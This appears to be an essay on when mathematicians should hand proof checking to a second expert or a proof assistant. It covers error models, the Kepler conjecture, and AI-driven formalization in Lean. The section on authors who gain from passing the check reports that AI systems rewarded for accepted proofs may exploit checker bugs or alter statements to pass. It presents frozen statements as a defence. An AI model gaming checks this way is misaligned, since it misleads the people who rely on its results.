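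Hickey had to use a SAT solver because no publicly available tool could translate general Verilog into Lean. A SAT solver is similar to an SMT solver but simpler, and works only with true and false. The three checkers, each built by a different agent, disagreed twice during the project, and the agents had to work out why.

The proofs cover less of the chip than the title might suggest. In the first version Hickey submitted, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) came from designs checked in Lean. The other 614 came from Verilog that agents wrote directly. Showing that the gates match this Verilog doesn't rule out errors in the Verilog itself.

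Hickey also kept a log of mistakes. In two weeks of the mathematical work that led up to the chip, the kernel and the agents' checks on one another caught about 250, including out-of-date citations, overstated measurements, and faults in the statements the agents were trying to prove. Hickey reports that no incorrect proof got into the record and says that the kernel makes this impossible. That claim is slightly too strong, given the soundness bugs in Lean's kernel that summer. The log supports Hickey's decision to spend human time on statements and designs.

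The cost of this work is hard to estimate. Hickey spent about 37 hours on the project during the last five days of the mathematical work, so the agents needed a lot of his time. He calculated how much verification added to the cost, but withdrew the figure the same day because it varied by a factor of 52 between runs. He also warns that the results come from one expert and may not apply to other people.

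Nobody has yet tested the chip itself. The manufacturer expects to deliver it in May 2027.

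## When should you stop relying on your own check?

The seL4 team spent about 20 person-years proving one program correct. Nobody would do that much work for a one-page lemma, but a million lines of Lean are too many to trust to your own reading. Between these extremes, the decision depends on how much work another check would take and how much harm it is likely to prevent.

### How the risk grows with length

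Suppose a proof has n steps, and each step has a chance e of hiding a fault that you miss. If one step in 200 is faulty, for example, and you overlook one fault in five, then e is 0.001. If the faults are independent, the chance that you have missed none is

(1 − e)^n

With e = 0.001, this falls quickly as the proof gets longer:

| Steps | Chance that you have missed no fault |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
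| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

Hume argued that doubts about single steps add up. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, use the same error rate and point out that a proof of more than 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error.

When the risk is small, it is roughly n × e, the number of steps times the risk per step. If e = 0.001, you can check only about 10 steps, perhaps a page, before the risk reaches 1%. A reader who is ten times as careful can check about 100.

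Nobody has measured e for research papers, but *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) gives a rough idea of what gets past authors and referees. Castillo-Ramirez had an AI model check a few dozen published papers in his own areas. It reported mistakes in five, and he confirmed the mistakes in all five. If there were 36 papers of 500 steps each, that would fit an e of about 0.0003. The true figure could be higher, since the AI may have missed some mistakes.

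### Why long proofs often survive

Even with e = 0.0003, a proof of 10,000 steps would have only a 5% chance of being free of faults. Yet mathematicians rely on proofs that long, and the theorems seldom turn out to be false. The formula overstates the risk partly because it assumes that any faulty step ruins the whole proof.

In many proofs, the steps support each other. Viteri and DeDeo compare a chain of 2k steps with two independent arguments of k steps each for the same conclusion. If each step has probability e of being wrong, the chain fails with probability 1 − (1 − e)^(2k). The pair fails only if both arguments do, which has probability (1 − (1 − e)^k)². With e = 0.001 and k = 100, the chain fails 18% of the time and the pair 0.9%.

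Viteri and DeDeo mapped which claims depend on which in 48 Coq proofs. They then simulated a reader whose confidence in a claim depends both on the claims that support it and on what follows from it. With an error rate of 1% per step, the simulated reader became more than 99% sure of most of the theorems. But the simulation measured only confidence. Viteri and DeDeo warn that a faulty proof can also lead to plausible conclusions and convince people, and they had no collection of invalid proofs for comparison.

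Mathematicians can often repair a faulty step, too. In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Jeremy Avigad asks how informal proofs can be reliable when formal ones are so fragile. According to Weatherall and Wolfson, he thinks standard methods work partly because they tolerate small errors. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, describes several flawed proofs that people could correct because the overall plan was sound. *Mathematical knowledge management is needed* contrasts "robust" proofs with "fragile" ones, and treats it as certain that the classification of finite simple groups contains errors and that people can repair them. That confidence may be justified, but one repair to the classification took 1,200 pages.

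Mathematicians also test a theorem on examples and notice when it conflicts with something they know. These tests can expose a false theorem but not a bad proof of a true one, as Kempe's faulty proof showed. The mathematician and cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein learned this from a paper he posted in March 2022, as he describes in *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025). He had searched hard for counterexamples to a theorem in the 2022 paper, found none, and then found what he took to be a proof. He usually checks everything he writes two or three times. In August a reader, Hovav Shacham, asked how he had obtained a particular step, and Bernstein realized that the proof was wrong. It depended on a lemma that he had never tested and that was easy to disprove.

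Testing the lemma would have helped, but more tests of the theorem would not have, because the theorem was true. A proof that divides a problem into thousands of cases also calls for caution, because a single missed case may contain the counterexample. So does a proof in a new area, where there are few known results for a false theorem to contradict.

### When another check is worth the cost

Let p be the chance that a fault remains after your own check, and q the chance that one remains after a further check. Let L be the cost of relying on a faulty result and C the cost of the further check. Hand the check over when

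(p − q) × L > C

Suppose a formal check would reduce the risk of an undetected error from 3% to 0.1%, a drop of 0.029. The check saves time on average if an error would waste more than about 34 times as many working days as the check takes (1/0.029 ≈ 34). A three-day check is therefore worth doing when an error would waste more than about 100 days.

The same rule applies to a second expert. In the earlier model of several readers, a second reader is worthwhile when an error would cost at least about 45 times as much as the reading, or about 60 times if there are some errors that no reader would catch.

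The value of another check depends on how much it reduces the risk, so a laborious check that reduces it only slightly may be a waste even for an important theorem, while a quick one can be worthwhile for a minor result. A formal check reduces the risk to 0.1% only if someone reads the formal statement carefully. Otherwise, q has to include the chance that Lean checked the wrong theorem.

Expertise in the field changes p, because you miss fewer faults and notice when a result looks too strong. But Bernstein was an expert checking his own work, so expertise is no reason to stop testing lemmas.

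If other people will build on the result, L includes their losses as well. Suppose each user would lose ten days to an error, and a formal check takes three days. The check saves each user an expected 0.29 days, so it isn't worth doing for one user but is worth doing for twenty, who save an expected 5.8 days in total. No single user has a reason to spend three days on it, so the author or the journal is better placed to arrange it.

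A proof that relies on heavy computation has far more steps than anyone can read. A person can still check the plan of the argument and what the program is meant to do, but should leave the arithmetic to a machine.

### Authors who gain from passing the check

The formula assumes that faults fall at random, which isn't true if the author benefits whenever a proof passes, right or wrong. A dishonest author can hide a fault where readers are least likely to look, or keep submitting bad proofs until one passes. If a checker catches 99% of bad proofs and someone submits 1,000 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^1,000, which is more than 99.99%.

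An AI system trained by rewarding accepted proofs is in a similar position, because it can learn tricks that get a proof accepted. Bernstein expects that automated tools will sometimes exploit a bug in a proof checker by accident. He says the resulting pseudo-proofs have "a competitive advantage", because the person using the tool wants to believe that the result is proved.

With such an author, even a short proof deserves an outside check, and your past success with honest authors is a poor guide to p. The author must also have no control over what counts as success. Bastounis and colleagues warn that an AI system could easily change the meaning of a text to get its translation accepted. Scott Armstrong, a mathematician in Paris, describes one precaution in *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026). He has the main theorem and the key lemmas written in Lean first and then "frozen", so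 that the AI agents writing the proofs can't alter them. This protects a statement from later changes, but a person still has to check that it was right when the agents froze it.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. They showed that any counterexample would correspond to a graph on a finite list. Computers produced the list, proved a large number of inequalities, and used them to help rule out the graphs one by one.

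Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls hoping his proof would be published quickly because the problem had a bad reputation. Around 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang had claimed a proof, and Hales had published counterexamples to parts of it. The review of Hales's own proof took years. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who held seminars on the proof, tested the programs for consistency and reconstructed the reasoning behind them. They found no errors and said they were 99% certain that the proof was sound, but they could not check every line of code. Henry Cohn, a journal editor, explains in *Mathematicians deliver formal proof of Kepler Conjecture* (2017) that they "just did not have the time or energy" to verify everything. The full proof appeared in 2006 without complete certification.

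Hales had meanwhile started a project, Flyspeck, to produce a formal proof. It finished in 2014 after about 20 work-years and produced roughly half a million lines of proof scripts. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours, but verifying the thousand or so inequalities takes about 5,000 hours of processor time.

Under the decision rule, this effort is hard to justify for one theorem. If the referees were right to be 99% certain and the formal proof reduced the risk of error from 1% to 0.1%, the 20 work-years were worthwhile only if an error would have caused a loss of more than 2,200 work-years. But Flyspeck also produced libraries and tools that others can use, and Hales had the broader aim of showing that people could formalize mathematics on this scale.

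The referees were right that the theorem was true, but they were somewhat too confident in the written proof. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, the project corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant was in the original proof of the "main estimate", the most technically difficult part of the text, and Hales and his colleagues were able to repair it. They also rewrote the whole proof to make it easier to formalize, so they do not claim to have verified the 1998 version.

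Even with proof assistants, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture depended on a person's judgement. One part of the proof is in Isabelle and the rest is in HOL Light. Somebody translated the statement of the Isabelle result by hand into HOL Light, where it is an unproved assumption. Hales calls this the weakest link in the project.

### What formalization costs now

In 2008 Hales, like Barendregt a year earlier, estimated that formalizing a page took about a week's work, or cost $150 if outsourced. Formalizing research could take much longer. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) describes the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which Peter Scholze proposed in December 2020 to find out whether one of his proofs was correct. A large team finished it in July 2022.

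Bernstein's experience was more encouraging. Between 2020 and 2023 he formalized results for four papers without AI, and each took him a few weeks. One 13-page proof took about three and a half weeks. For the paper with the false lemma, he proved the theorems in Lean over 15 days, then again in HOL Light over 12. Coming up with the theorems had taken far longer, so he considered the extra work acceptable. He left two other papers unformalized because he thought adding the background missing from the libraries would take months.

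In 2024, the largest formalization projects were still beyond most people. Asher (2026) notes in *Formalize everything, now!* that Kevin Buzzard had just received about £934,000 for a five-year project that aimed only to reduce the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s. In 2026, Anthropic's agents formalized the whole proof in 11 days.

Individuals can now do similar work on a smaller scale. Armstrong and his collaborators formalized a 145-page paper of his in about 36 hours, and he recommends AI subscriptions that cost $200 each. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (2026), Dmitriy Traytel reports formalizing a recent paper in financial mathematics, a subject he says he is "quite clueless" about. He mostly told Claude to formalize the paper in Isabelle and then encouraged it to keep going. Three weeks later he had a finished proof of more than 100,000 lines.

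At the 2008 rate of one page a week, formalizing Armstrong's 145 pages would have taken 145 weeks. If that reduces the risk of an error from 3% to 0.1%, it is worthwhile only if an error would waste about 5,000 weeks of one person's work, or almost a century. If AI agents write the proof and a person spends three days setting up the project and reading the statements, the threshold falls to about 100 working days. Many research papers take longer than that to write, so an author may now have good reason to formalize one even if nobody else uses the formalization.

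The threshold will not fall to zero, because people still have to read the statements. *Paper2Lean* (Liang, 2026) describes a system that formalized 20 research papers on optimization. All 20 projects compiled with no gaps in the proofs, but people had to review and correct their meaning before release. Traytel says he is in no position to discuss the mathematics in his own project, so someone else has to judge its formal statement.

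Formalizing a proof can also take a lot of work when the background it needs is missing from Lean's library, Mathlib. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested leading AI models on 341 theorems from advanced mathematics. Their success depended less on the area of mathematics than on whether they could build the missing definitions and lemmas. People also have to read the new definitions, so a long paper in an area that Mathlib covers well may take less work to check than a short one in an area it barely covers.

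### A working mathematician's routine

Mitchell Taylor, who works on differential equations among other subjects, describes taking a course on Lean in 2025 in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026). He says he was probably the worst student in the class, but that about ten hours of teaching were enough for him later to check with confidence that his papers were formalized correctly. In early 2026, he and a collaborator had two joint papers formalized in Lean within a month.

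When he only wants to know whether a theorem is right, he lets AI write the Lean code with little guidance. When he wants to explore how a proof fits together, he guides the definitions and statements himself. He also uses Lean for "checkpoints" while he is still working on a paper. A paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations typically has five or six largely separate parts, which must all fit together at the end. If each of six parts had a 95% chance of being right, all six would be right only 74% of the time. By checking each part as he finishes it, he finds a mistake before he has built the rest of the paper on it. In the decision rule, this reduces L as well as the risk.

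*A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, provides prompts for formalizing papers under 150 pages that need no background beyond Mathlib. To practise reading formal statements, their group asked an AI model for two Lean versions of the same theorem, one faithful and one with a subtle error, and tried to tell which was which.

### A second expert or a machine?

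A second expert is the better choice when you doubt the statement more than the steps. An expert can tell you that a definition is too narrow or that somebody proved the result years ago, and can ask about the one step that looks odd, as Shacham did. Sometimes the right person to ask is the author. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) presents a system that stops and consults the author whenever a statement has more than one reading, because only the author knows what it is meant to say.

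An expert is also better if you want to reuse the written argument, since Lean may have checked a different one.

A proof assistant is better for long calculations, for proofs with many similar cases, and when you have reason to distrust the author. It is also better for proofs that keep changing. Whenever Bernstein weakens an assumption in a handwritten proof, he has to recheck everything that depends on it. With a formal proof, he makes the change and sees which steps fail.

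It often makes sense to use both a second expert and a proof assistant. Bernstein argues that referees who receive a formal proof can spend less time worrying about errors and more on whether a paper is interesting and new. To help referees compare the original and formal statements, he gave each theorem in one paper its own page, which shows the original wording above the Lean and HOL Light versions and explains the notation. An informal AI check like Castillo-Ramirez's is an easy first step, since it can point you to a mistake before you try anything else. But if it finds nothing, that is much weaker evidence than a formal proof.

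### Four cases

For a one-page lemma, a check that reduces the risk of an error from 1% to 0.1% is worthwhile only if an error would waste more than about 110 times as much time as the check takes. If formalizing the lemma takes an hour, the error would have to waste more than about 14 working days. Your own reading is usually enough unless a larger project depends on the lemma.

No one can read a million lines of proof reliably. Even a reader who missed an average of one fault per million lines would have only a 37% chance of catching every fault in a proof that long.

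For a proof about a cryptographic library, the harm an error could do matters more than the proof's length. A fault exposes everyone who uses the library, and attackers deliberately look for faults. Bernstein cites a HOL Light proof by John Harrison that a fast machine-language program correctly computes an encryption function based on elliptic curves. Readers who rely on that proof have to accept its definitions of both the machine language and the mathematics.

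The risks in the table are calculated with ten steps per page and e = 0.001, without accounting for steps that support each other.

| Case | Risk if you rely on your own reading | Who or what should check it | What to check yourself |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-page lemma | About 1% | Usually nobody else, unless much depends on it or you distrust the author | Every step, and a few examples |
| 60-page paper | Up to 45% | A proof assistant if its library covers the background; otherwise a second expert | The main idea, the formal statement and any new definitions |
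| Million-line AI proof | Too high for your reading to count as a check | Several kernels, using a statement the AI system can't change | The formal statement and the definitions behind it, with an expert if the subject is new to you |
| Verified cryptographic library | Unacceptable, because one fault could harm every user | A kernel for the proof, a cryptographer for the specification and testers for the unproved parts | Whether the proof covers the version you use and the properties you need |
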